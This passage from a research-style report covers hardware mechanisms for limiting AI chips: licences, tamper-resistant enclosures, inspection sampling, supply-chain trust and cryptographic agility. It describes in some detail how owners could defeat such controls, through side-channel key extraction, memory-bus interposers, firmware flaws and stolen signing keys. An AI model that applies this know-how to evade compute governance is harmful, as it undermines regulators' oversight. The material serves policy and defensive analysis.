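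Petrie and colleagues, including Davidad, concede that early versions probably could not restrict future updates in this way. Engineers would need a formal language precise enough to define a "backdoor" or "phoning home". They would need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever change, so it would have to be correct from the start. The signers would also have to agree to limit their own power. Until then, a data diode would keep the owner's data from leaving, whatever the firmware did, but a hostile update could still stop or corrupt the owner's work.

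### What exists and what is still on paper

The closest product on sale is Nvidia's confidential computing, its version of the trusted execution environment. It first protected jobs on a single H100. Nvidia later added a mode that covers eight H100s or H200s and the four switches that connect them, but it doesn't encrypt the direct links between the GPUs. The newer Blackwell chips have circuits for encrypting those links, and Nvidia now lists support for using them with up to eight B200s or B300s. Nvidia reports that models answering prompts in this setup run at up to 98 per cent of their normal speed.

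Nvidia's 580 series drivers supported confidential computing on the B200 for one GPU at a time, according to their release notes. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported eight-GPU systems working with the 590 series. Ansari's April 2026 survey is out of date in describing the feature as limited to one GPU.

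Meta used about 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. With eight chips per server, an auditor would have to combine evidence from about 2,000 separate groups. FlexHEG uses the interlocks' records for this. Confidential computing also places no limit on the owner, because it protects a forbidden training run as well as a permitted one.

FlexHEG itself is much less advanced. The 2024 report described a parallel effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that monitors a chip by measuring its power use in detail.

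An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, forecast "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025 and aimed to bring every component to at least level 7 on the nine-point technology readiness scale. In April 2026, Ansari placed flexHEG at level 2 or 3, the levels for plausible ideas without working prototypes. The forecast seems to have been too optimistic.

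Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. Their roadmap would cost $10 million to $100 million, and its four projects would take about 50 to 90 person-years in total. They estimated that deployment could come within two to four years if the parts fitted easily into existing servers. Counting from April 2025, that is 2027 at the earliest and more likely 2028 or 2029.

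Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may compromise on security. These might rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras, and erase the software that starts the machine if a sensor detects an intruder. The researchers think a very high standard of physical protection could take several years to reach.

They have also given up the strongest form of the original idea. In the August 2024 memo, they hoped that checks on the chip would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. Eight months later, Petrie and colleagues wrote that fully automatic checking on the device "appears unlikely to be feasible". Chips cannot observe malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a processor to test them against a hostile owner. The group still thinks that simple rules, such as a cap on operations, could run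 automatically. Checking other rules would require the owner to share records with people. It suggests, for example, a supervised room where an inspector reads the records and leaves with only what he or she can remember.

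## What happens when the chip's owner attacks it?

Usage licences, location checks and guarantee processors work only while the chip keeps its key secret and continues to run its checks. Because the chip sits in the owner's building, the owner can try to extract the key or disable the checks.

Most chip security depends on the owner locking the server room, reporting break-ins and installing updates. An owner who wants to escape a limit controls the chip's power supply, temperature and network. They can spend months on an attack and buy extra chips to practise on, even if that ruins them. Nvidia designed the H100's protections for cloud companies whose customers share machines. Ansari quotes a RAND report's finding that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not claim its confidential computing can withstand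 sophisticated physical tampering.

### Ways to attack a chip

The cheapest attacks exploit mistakes in the firmware or the design and need only a computer. Such a mistake might let an owner reuse a licence, load unapproved code or read out a key. An owner might also rewrite a program to avoid the circuits a limit controls. Ansari lists this among the threats to embedded off-switches.

Other attacks disturb the chip's power or timing at a critical moment, so it miscalculates. A check that should reject unsigned firmware may then accept it. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on secure boot. Designers can make the chip repeat important checks and compare the results, or add sensors that detect the disturbance.

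A chip's power use and radio emissions also vary slightly with the numbers it is processing, so measuring them while the chip signs messages can reveal its key. Ansari thinks a well-funded private group could do this with equipment already on sale. The usual defence is to add circuitry that makes these signals look the same whatever the key is. Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors planned for each block of an embedded off-switch leave room for it. But even if the protection tripled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would use only 1.5 per cent of an H100's transistors, so the design work may be a bigger obstacle than the space.

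With more money, an attacker can open the chip's package and read or alter the circuits directly. This takes the kind of laboratory that chipmakers use to diagnose faulty chips, and a slip can destroy the chip. (An attacker might instead add a backdoor during manufacture, before the owner ever receives the chip.)

### Defences and what they cost

Tamper-resistant hardware makes a physical attack slower and more expensive. Designers can bury sensitive wires under other layers, or put the guarantee processor beside fragile parts that an intruder would probably break. These measures need no battery and cannot raise a false alarm. But an owner with enough time may still get through, and nobody else will know.

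Tamper-evident hardware can use the kinds of seals and round-the-clock cameras that nuclear inspectors use. Petrie and Aarne think these would be fairly simple to adapt, especially as data centres already have cameras, but they note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated. Seals also need ongoing inspection, because a broken one reveals tampering only when somebody checks it.

Tamper-responsive hardware detects an attack and responds automatically. In a typical design, a fine mesh of conducting wire runs through the walls of the enclosure, and a circuit constantly measures its electrical properties. Drilling through the wall changes the measurement and sets off the response. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, odd voltages and sudden changes in temperature. All of these defenses need a battery, because otherwise an owner could unplug the machine and open it without triggering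 them. The designer has to decide what happens when the battery runs down. If the chip stays usable, the owner can wait until the battery is dead and then open the enclosure. If the chip disables itself, long storage could ruin it.

The response has to match the threat. Wiping the keys protects secrets and stops the chip from signing attestations, but its arithmetic circuits still work. An owner who has removed the licence check no longer needs the keys, so a limit on future use requires a response that disables the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne describe three:

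- Capacitors store charge during normal operation and release it as a damaging surge. Engineers could add these to existing designs.
- Antifuses are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them across a chip that works only while they are open. This means changing the chip itself.
- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, destroys the circuits beneath it. This is the most experimental.

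A physically unclonable function, or PUF, needs no battery. It measures small manufacturing variations in a component and calculates a key from them whenever the chip needs one, so no key is stored while the power is off. If the component is a mesh in the enclosure wall, breaking the wall changes the measurements, and the key can no longer be calculated. However, generating the key may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. While in use, the key also passes through ordinary circuits, where an attacker might read it.

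A PUF limits future use only if the chip cannot run without the key, for instance because the key decrypts its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained that firmware once could unlock every chip of the same type, and that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

Buyers of security hardware rely on a US government standard, FIPS 140, which has four levels. Broadly, level 2 requires evidence of tampering, level 3 also requires the device to respond when someone opens a cover, and level 4 requires it to detect intrusion from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a level 4 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. They still conclude that states can probably defeat the best current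 enclosures. They could not estimate the cost per device, which matters most to an owner with thousands of chips.

### Heat and repairs

Those certified devices hold small processors that protect cryptographic keys. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of that heat has to pass through the enclosure.

The wall can go between the chip and its cooling plate, where it must be very thin and conduct heat well. It can also go around both, but then air or liquid must pass through openings that an attacker could use. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path to the chip, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. Neither idea appears to have been publicly tested at an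 AI chip's full power.

Sealing a whole rack is easier than sealing each chip, but a failure inside the seal becomes more likely. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year mentioned earlier, about 80 per cent of 72-chip racks would lose at least one chip in five years. Adding four spare chips to each rack, an increase of about 6 per cent, would be enough for roughly 97 per cent of racks. These figures leave out cables, pumps and network cards, which also fail. Spares suit Nvidia's racks, where central switches connect the chips, better than Google's grid layout, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours. An attacker who opens a sealed rack also gets access to many chips at once.

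### The cost of false alarms

Sensors sometimes react to a knock, a power fault or a failed component. If 1 per cent of enclosures raised a false alarm each year, an owner of 100,000 individually sealed chips would lose 1,000 of them. At $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, that is $30 million a year.

Training could probably continue. Meta's Llama run had nearly nine interruptions a day on about 16,000 chips, and three more a day would be a nuisance. The larger problem is that the owner would permanently lose almost 5 per cent of the fleet over five years, which is as much extra cost as Petrie and Aarne thought owners would accept to satisfy a regulation. To keep false alarms to one a month, the yearly rate would have to be about 0.012 per cent, or one chip in 8,300. No manufacturer seems to have published a measured false-alarm rate for an enclosure around an AI chip.

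Adding sensors increases the risk of false alarms. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system at a single point. If each of ten independent sensors has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the system's rate is about 1 per cent a year. Requiring two sensors to agree would nearly eliminate random alarms, but an attacker could then set off one sensor without triggering the response.

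A milder response is to wipe the chip's keys and let the manufacturer restore them after examining the chip, so the owner loses some working time instead of a chip. But an owner could alter a chip, report a false alarm and ask for new keys, so somebody would have to examine all 1,000 chips each year. Destroying the chips avoids those examinations, but the owner loses the chips, and anyone who can set off the sensors can sabotage the data centre.

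### What attackers have managed so far

The closest precedent for a limit on a GPU's owner is Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining. In February 2021, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a gaming card that ran at roughly half speed when it detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards available for gamers, and it protected the limiter with checks between the card's chip, its firmware and the driver, the software a computer uses to control the card. A month later, Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally lifted the limit, and copies were already circulating by the time it withdrew the driver. Nvidia extended the limiter to other cards in May 2021. Miners gradually recovered part of the lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored nearly all of it on most of the limited cards.

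The limiter lasted about 15 months against people who wanted to earn a little more from cards they owned. Once one group had found a way round it, anyone could download the workaround. The limiter also had to recognise a type of work, which is harder than checking a licence. The driver that Nvidia released by accident is the more worrying precedent for licensing, because Nvidia had signed it and a signature check cannot detect the manufacturer's mistakes.

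In 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They extracted an Intel processor's attestation key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date.

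With that key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected area of the server's main processor, so they could present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and run AI work unprotected, without breaking into the GPU. A chip's owner might therefore use a valid report from one chip to hide work on another from a regulator. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

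*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) went further with a device made from $159 of parts, which runs at the memory's normal speed and takes minutes to install. The attack resembles an owner writing an old licence record back into a chip, because server processors can tell whether memory is encrypted but not whether it is current. On Intel machines, the researchers made their own system pass attestation as if it were running someone else's trusted software. Intel's stronger memory protection does not prevent this, because the attacker is forging the record of a system they control, as a chip's owner would be. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), it was the first attack to alter what a fully updated system of this type holds in memory, rather than only read it.

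Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such physical attacks are outside the scope of what Intel's products defend against. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no fix, for the same reason. SecurityWeek noted that both companies had responded the same way to the earlier attacks. Their position is reasonable for products that protect a customer in a well-run data centre, but it leaves out the case where the chip's owner is the attacker.

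A fix would need new hardware. Intel gave up some protection when it moved from encrypting 512 MB of memory on personal computers to 1 TB on servers, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot correct this with an update. An older Intel design resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor*, a September 2026 paper on endorsing trusted machines, therefore considers it unrealistic to wait for hardware fixes. The paper adds that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack, and Chuang and colleagues found that some users had begun to accept only processors known to be in such places. This does not help when the attacker owns the data centre. Users also cannot rely on a remote check of a processor's location instead, because the check depends on the same kind of key that these attacks steal.

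Some recent attacks needed no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's protected virtual machines that can read their memory and forge their attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software running on outdated firmware can extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its signing keys. An attacker with that secret could make an insecure machine appear up to date.

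All these results concern server processors. An H100's main memory is in the same package as its processor, so an attacker could not insert a device between them in the same way. It is unknown whether the GPU's own protections would withstand equally determined researchers.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a tamper-responsive enclosure around an AI data-centre chip. The nearest public experiment tested only the response to tampering. In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at Security BSides Las Vegas, a hardware developer named Mehmet described testing small explosive charges on GPUs in eight set-ups. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The recommended arrangement worked, but the results include only one test of it. It would also require permits, trained staff and new shipping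 rules, which most data centres would probably not welcome.

AMD has announced a gentler approach. Its November 2026 press release, carried by TechPowerUp as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, describes chips with a second layer of silicon, filled with sensors, bonded to the back. The chip will not start if somebody tampers with or removes that layer. The chips are for defence, industrial and networking equipment, and their peak speed on 8-bit numbers is less than a fifth of an H100's. AMD expects production in the first half of 2028. The announcement suggests that a chipmaker can build tamper detection into a commercial processor, though not yet at the power levels of AI training.

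### Breaking one chip or breaking them all

The mining limiter failed everywhere at once because owners could defeat it by downloading software. Opening an enclosure unlocks only the chips inside, so the attacker has to repeat the work for each enclosure. To an owner of 100,000 chips, this difference matters more than whether an attack is possible at all.

| What the attacker obtains | Work needed on each further chip | What can contain the damage |
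|---|---|---|
| A flaw in firmware | Almost none | An update, if licences refuse old versions |
| A flaw in permanent circuits | Little, if software can exploit it | Usually only a new generation of chips |
| The issuer's signing key | None | A replacement key, if the chip can accept one |
| One chip's private key | A new theft for each identity | A register that rejects that key |
| One opened enclosure | The whole job again | Alarms, and the price of ruined chips |

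If chips share a secret, an owner who physically extracts it from one chip can use it to attack the others. The basic precaution is to give every chip its own private key and put only public keys in common storage. A register of chips also helps, because the issuer can notice if 10,000 machines answer with one stolen key and stop accepting it.

The chip number in each licence has a similar effect. If licences also specify a minimum firmware version, an owner can exploit a software flaw only until the current licences expire. This does not help if the flaw lets the owner skip the licence check, because the chip then no longer needs a licence.

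*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts thousands of security blocks on each chip, so that an owner would have to repeat an attack many times to defeat a single chip. If all the blocks have the same design, they also share any mistake in it, so the paper calls for diverse blocks as well as redundant ones. That gives engineers more designs to check. The owner cannot replace the public key wired into each block, but neither can the issuer if somebody steals the matching signing key.

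Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. That is plausible for laboratory work. If each chip took a technician one day, 100,000 chips would take 400 people a year. But having to repeat an attack is a good defence only if each repetition is expensive, and some physical attacks are quick. Suppose a regulator relied on evidence from the main processor in each eight-GPU server, and an attack like DDRop took ten minutes per server. An owner of 100,000 GPUs would need about $2 million in parts and a year's work by one technician to alter all 12,500 servers. The GPUs themselves would have cost about $3 billion.

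Tamper response raises that expense even when it is unreliable. If a chip costs V, each attempt costs a, and the response destroys the chip with probability q, then

average cost of one unlocked chip = (V + a) ÷ (1 − q).

If a chip costs $30,000 and each attempt takes $1,000 of work, an attacker pays an average of $31,000 per successful attack when the chip has no tamper response, $62,000 when the response ruins the chip half the time, and $310,000 when it does so nine times in ten. A government might still pay $310,000 each for a few hundred chips, but probably not for 100,000. These figures assume that attackers never improve, although they learn something from each ruined chip.

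### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Nobody can promise a chip that withstands attack by a state, so Ansari proposes a lower standard. Chips should make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and private groups, and a state that attacks its own chips should leave evidence that inspectors can find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It combines seals, cameras, records and visits, and does not depend on any one of them being unbreakable.

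Sampling makes this practical. If a share f of an owner's chips are altered and inspectors examine n chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the chips have been altered and inspectors examine 300 at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. That chance is almost the same for a fleet of 100,000 chips or a million, so an inspection team could do the job in days. If the seals reveal tampering only half the time, the inspectors need to examine 600 chips for the same chance. Checking seals would fail at any sample size if the owner could forge them perfectly, so inspectors might also cut open a few chips and compare their circuits with the published design. Destroying 300 H100s would cost about $9 million, or 0.3 per cent of the value of a fleet of 100,000.

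However, the danger depends on the number of altered chips rather than their share. In a fleet of 100,000, 1 per cent is 1,000 chips, which at 40 per cent efficiency would need more than nine months to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In a fleet of a million, it is 10,000 chips, which would need 29 days. An annual visit would probably find the altered chips in the larger fleet, but long after they had finished a model. The IAEA has a similar problem, and bases its inspection goals on how quickly a state could turn material into a weapon, with a target of about a month for the most dangerous kinds. Checking 300 chips a month would take little labour but would require a great deal of access.

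Limits on bandwidth are harder to inspect, because an owner may need to alter only a few chips to carry data between pods. If ten chips in 100,000 are altered, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including one. Inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 chips for a 95 per cent chance, so they would do better to inspect the cables.

Accidents also weaken the evidence. Suppose technicians accidentally damage 1 per cent of seals in a year. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at an honest data centre would then have a 95 per cent chance of finding a broken seal. They would expect about three broken seals from an honest owner and six from one who had also altered 1 per cent of the chips, a difference that chance could easily explain. With 3,000 chips, they would expect about 30 and 60, which is a clear difference. With a small sample, they would have to investigate each broken seal to find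 out whether somebody had changed the chip behind it.

The nuclear comparison is weakest after inspectors find a violation. If they find diverted uranium early, they may be able to recover it before it becomes a weapon. They can also take away altered chips, but the owner may already have copied the finished model elsewhere.

All of this depends on inspectors having access. The IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects, and a buyer of smuggled chips will not invite inspectors in. Where inspectors do have access, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* observes that physical inspections can often substitute for advanced chip technology. Inspectors can count machines, install cameras and check the network without special circuits. Tamper-evident chips would then mainly reduce how often inspectors need to visit and how much they need to see.

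A regulator can give an owner a reason to let inspectors in by renewing licences only after a satisfactory inspection. This works on an owner that still needs licences to run chips, such as one that has altered 1 per cent of its fleet and wants to keep using the rest. An owner that has already unlocked every chip no longer needs renewals, so it loses nothing by refusing an inspection.

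## Who has to be trusted to design and make the chips?

Protecting a chip from tampering by its owner helps only if the chip left the factory in the state the regulator expects. The people who design, make and update a chip can get round its limit without opening an enclosure, often on every copy at once. They can also add functions that nobody agreed to, such as a hidden off switch or a way to read the owner's data. An American regulator mostly has to worry that somebody will leave a way round the limit, while a Chinese company that buys American chips mostly has to worry about the off switch.

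### From design to delivery

The designer of chip 4471, a company such as Nvidia, draws most of the circuits and buys others ready-made from suppliers. An engineer at any of these firms could add a circuit that lets a specially written program bypass the licence check. A less obvious method would be to weaken the random-number generator so that its numbers repeat, which would let an owner reuse old licences and would look like an ordinary mistake. Aarne and Petrie recall old suspicions that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards, one of them a random-number generator. A designer could also understate the chip's speed, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists false specifications as an obstacle to counting operations. All of this would harm the regulator, or a rival state that has accepted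 the same limits, but a designer could also harm the buyer by adding a secret shutdown command.

The factory, usually one of TSMC's, prints the circuits through masks, which work like stencils. Somebody who altered a mask could add or disconnect a few transistors on every chip in the run, which could harm the regulator or the buyer. This is easier to detect than most tampering because any chip from the run will show the change. The factory could also print more chips than it reports, but those chips would still need licences if the limit is part of the circuits.

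Another plant then joins the processor to its memory. If the design uses a separate guarantee processor and enclosure, workers add those too, and somebody could divert some of the AI chips before that step and sell them with no limit. Petrie and Aarne point out that this is much harder if the guarantee processor is part of the AI chip, because the same mask prints both.

Each chip also needs a private key. If the factory generates and installs these, anyone who copies its list of keys can impersonate any of the chips, and no seal or sensor will reveal the theft. The regulator's location checks and attestations would then be worthless, as would any promise to the buyer that relies on the same key. Chips can avoid this by generating their own keys and giving the factory only the public halves. The factory could still put false entries in the register, which might later let an ordinary computer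 impersonate a diverted AI chip.

In a chip with an embedded off-switch, the issuer's public key is the part most worth altering. An attacker who replaced it in the mask could license every chip in the run, but genuine licences would fail and the issuer would soon notice. Adding a second key beside the first would let the attacker license the chips without causing those failures.

### The key that signs the firmware

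Whoever signs a chip's firmware can still change how the chip behaves after it is sold. An H100's owner cannot remove a licence check, but somebody with Nvidia's signing key could do so easily. They would write a version without the check, give it a higher version number so the chip accepts it as an update, sign it and send it to any owner who wanted it. They could as easily write a version that stops one country's chips or copies data from them.

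Whoever holds the firmware key has more control than any other party in the supply chain. An altered mask affects one production run, but the key works on every chip that accepts it, including those already in use, and the holder doesn't need physical access to them. A leak could also go unnoticed for years, until somebody used the key.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a chip could cancel its maker's key and accept one from the party that checks compliance. Cancelling keys is routine in other cryptographic systems, but the chip has to support it. The new holder would have the same power as the old one, so rival states would probably want to split the key among several signers, as flexHEG does for rule updates.

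Even then, the new holder would depend on the chipmaker for trustworthy start-up code and for the correct fingerprint of the firmware. Secure boot begins with code in permanent memory, and if that code is malicious, it can hide its own faults from every later check. To rule this out, inspectors would have to take some chips apart and read the memory directly. Inspectors also have to compare the firmware fingerprint they receive with the correct one, which the chipmaker normally supplies. The paper suggests that the two sides could work out the correct value together by simulating a proper start-up.

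An honest chipmaker can still leave flaws in its chips, and outsiders get few chances to find them. The same paper noted in July 2025 that Nvidia had no bug bounty, a standing reward for people who report security holes, and that its GPUs had no region reserved for security. A broader-purpose processor handled security alongside other jobs, which makes it harder to protect.

### Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the others

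The few companies that make a hardware mandate practical would also have to be trusted, some more than others. Nvidia designs the chips and signs their firmware, so it could undo a limit alone. TSMC could alter chips or print extra ones, but it has no firmware key. ASML's machines print whatever mask a factory loads, so ASML has little chance to tamper with a licence check, but it must be trusted to keep a truthful record of where its machines are. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chipmaking machines and inspecting them at random, to check that no factory is secretly producing chips without the mechanism.

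These companies operate under the laws of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. This makes it easier for the US government to impose a rule on them, but it also gives the Chinese government good reason to distrust the resulting chips.

The concentration may not last. Ansari argues that the period in which this concentration makes hardware limits practical is getting shorter, and cites an estimate that chips with these limits would take four years to spread widely after the 18 months to four years of development mentioned earlier. If chipmakers started development in December 2026, the limits would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

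Nvidia already has serious competitors. Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centres, AMD sells chips to others, and Huawei is the best-known Chinese designer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists Nvidia, Google, Huawei and the British company Graphcore as having built or announced some form of confidential computing. Some of the technology needed for a common standard is therefore spread across several companies. But Aarne and Petrie warn that these features are often so closely tied to a company's other secret designs that a government could not simply order rival companies to copy them.

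If every company builds its own version, a regulator has to check every design and trust every firmware key, and a buyer who wants to escape the limit will look for the weakest version. With a shared module, the regulator would have one design to check. The closest thing to one is Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced together in 2022. It handles a chip's identity and firmware checks, so a licence meter would still have to be designed separately, and China would have to decide whether to accept a module that four American companies started.

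### How rivals could accept the same chip

An open design is the obvious starting point, because each side's experts could search it for flaws. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend building the guarantee processor on Caliptra or OpenTitan, both open designs. Aarne and Petrie would also have the designers justify every choice, since a backdoor is hard to defend on technical grounds. They think existing designs could probably be adapted for the processor and its software. But they expect that rivals may need to develop a new enclosure together, because nobody can prove mathematically that a casing will keep people out.

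Proofs work much better for software. Davidad cites a programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that produced software free of exploitable bugs between 2013 and 2017. He expects AI to make such proofs much easier to produce.

Even if a chip's design is open, the chip in a particular server may not follow it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a chip could include an open root of trust as a decoy that has no control over the chip. Inspectors therefore have to check how the rest of the chip connects to the root of trust.

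Aarne and Petrie would also have rivals watch the manufacturing. Production machines would make only the agreed processor unless an international official unlocked them. Cameras and an observer from each bloc would monitor the site, and a separate organisation would test every processor. Processors would be assigned to testing centres at random, and devices to buyers at random, so anyone who had corrupted a batch could not arrange to buy it. An attacker would have to defeat several of these measures at once, which would be very hard if the target were a small guarantee processor with its own production line. The same controls would be harder to run on millions of AI chips a year, which is a strong argument for keeping the trusted part small. Embedded off-switches would not have a small trusted part, because outsiders would have to check circuits all over a secret design.

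The last step is to take finished devices apart. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in 1,000 thoroughly, including setting off the tamper response, and photographing the circuits of some of them. By the sampling arithmetic used earlier for inspections, this would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered devices and a 1 per cent chance of detecting a batch of ten. But Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need only one compromised device to smuggle a powerful model out of the protected system.

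Technicians photograph a chip by removing its layers one by one and scanning each with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. They can work faster by stripping many copies of the chip to different layers, or by scanning only the security circuits. They then have to confirm that the photographed layout implements the published design. They could run the design software again and compare the layouts, but a modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may not produce the same layout twice.

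Tests that leave the chip intact could cover every device. X-rays from a particle accelerator can show circuits without taking the chip apart, though at fine detail a scan covers only a tiny area. Electrical tests are cheaper and look for chips whose power use or other behaviour differs from the rest. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) recommends such tests for older microcontrollers and off-the-shelf parts, which are much simpler than an AI chip. Electrical tests are worse than imaging at locating an added circuit, and may need large samples to keep false alarms down.

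Rivals who cannot agree on one maker could use several. In the simplest version, each of two blocs supplies a guarantee processor built to the same specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. An owner would need a flaw in both processors to evade the limits, but either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. With three makers and a majority vote, no single maker could stop the chips, though any two could together. Everyone would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them secure.

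| Method | How far along it is | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | OpenTitan and Caliptra exist, but neither is a complete guarantee processor | Chips that depart from the design, and flaws that every reviewer overlooks |
| Witnessed production | A proposal for AI chips, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates ordinary factory inspections as feasible within a year | Flaws in the agreed design |
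| Destructive sampling | Chipmakers already use the techniques to study faults, but not on this scale | A handful of altered chips, copied keys and later firmware |
| Electrical screening | Researchers aim it mainly at simpler chips | Small changes that stay inactive during the test |
| Duplicate processors | An idea whose details nobody has worked out | Makers who collude, and mistakes in the shared specification |

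A guarantee processor could also run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne like FPGAs because their regular structure is easier to inspect. If engineers vary the configuration from one device to the next, the factory cannot know in advance which transistors to sabotage.

### Cryptography that nobody can replace

Embedded off-switches would have one weakness even if every manufacturer were honest. In the design described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the public key wired into each block works only with ECDSA, a type of signature based on elliptic curves. There should be no practical way to calculate the issuer's signing key from the public key. If somebody found one, they could use the public key from any chip to write licences for every chip that has the same one. The issuer could not fix this with an update, because the check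 is part of the circuit.

That possibility became less remote on 5 December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithm and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

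Nobody has publicly confirmed that ECDSA is affected. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier took the US government's advice as a sign that somebody had broken elliptic-curve systems. Schneier doubted that the break exposed systems in use, but later said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used curve, was broken.

An attack too expensive to use on an ordinary website might still be worthwhile against AI chips, because one signing key could unlock a whole fleet for years. Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch of chips, which would help because an attacker would have to pay again for each batch.

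Other mechanisms have the same problem. If somebody broke the type of signature that secure boot checks, an owner could sign firmware as the manufacturer. An owner could also calculate a chip's private key from its public key, without opening the chip, and then answer location checks from anywhere.

On 2 December, before the joint statement, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency advised them to deal with equipment that nobody can patch, and that new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that the agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. An AI chip that can check only ECDSA signatures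 would be equipment of this kind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million H100s with faulty security would cost $120 billion.

The newer algorithms are a better choice, but their signatures are larger. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how NIST, the US standards agency, plans to move to them. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, one of the new standards, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA. For a chip with ten thousand blocks, each renewal would grow from 640 KB to about 24 MB.

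It would also be unwise to wire in only one of these algorithms. Otto reports that separate research by Anthropic found no practical attack but left the company somewhat less confident in the long-run strength of ML-DSA and a related standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme.

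NIST recommends "crypto agility", the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and firmware without disrupting security or operations. In a chip that limits its owner, this ability is useful but also gives attackers another target. Petrie wired in the public key so that nobody could change it after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. One compromise is to build in two unrelated algorithms and require a valid signature from each before any replacement. Davidad wants post-quantum circuits in the hardware from the beginning, because owners may need them before the chip wears out.

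Petrie's remedy is to mix different kinds of block on the same chip, some of them with post-quantum algorithms. An owner who could forge ECDSA licences still could not use the chip, because the other blocks would not work. Some blocks would use AES, a cipher in which the chip and the issuer share a secret key. Others would use no cryptography. The factory would fill each of these with 10,000 random bits and give the issuer a copy. For each licence, the block would pick 50 positions at random, and the issuer would have to supply the bits stored there.

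After five years of monthly licences, an owner who had kept the old ones would know up to half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the remaining bits for one request would then take about a year, at one try a second. An owner who could keep asking for new requests and attempt only the easy ones could probably cut this to about a month, roughly as long as the licence would last. The owner would also have to succeed on every such block in the chip. Stealing the list of secrets would be far easier. The factory would have to handle the list once, and the issuer would have to protect it for as long as the chips were in use.

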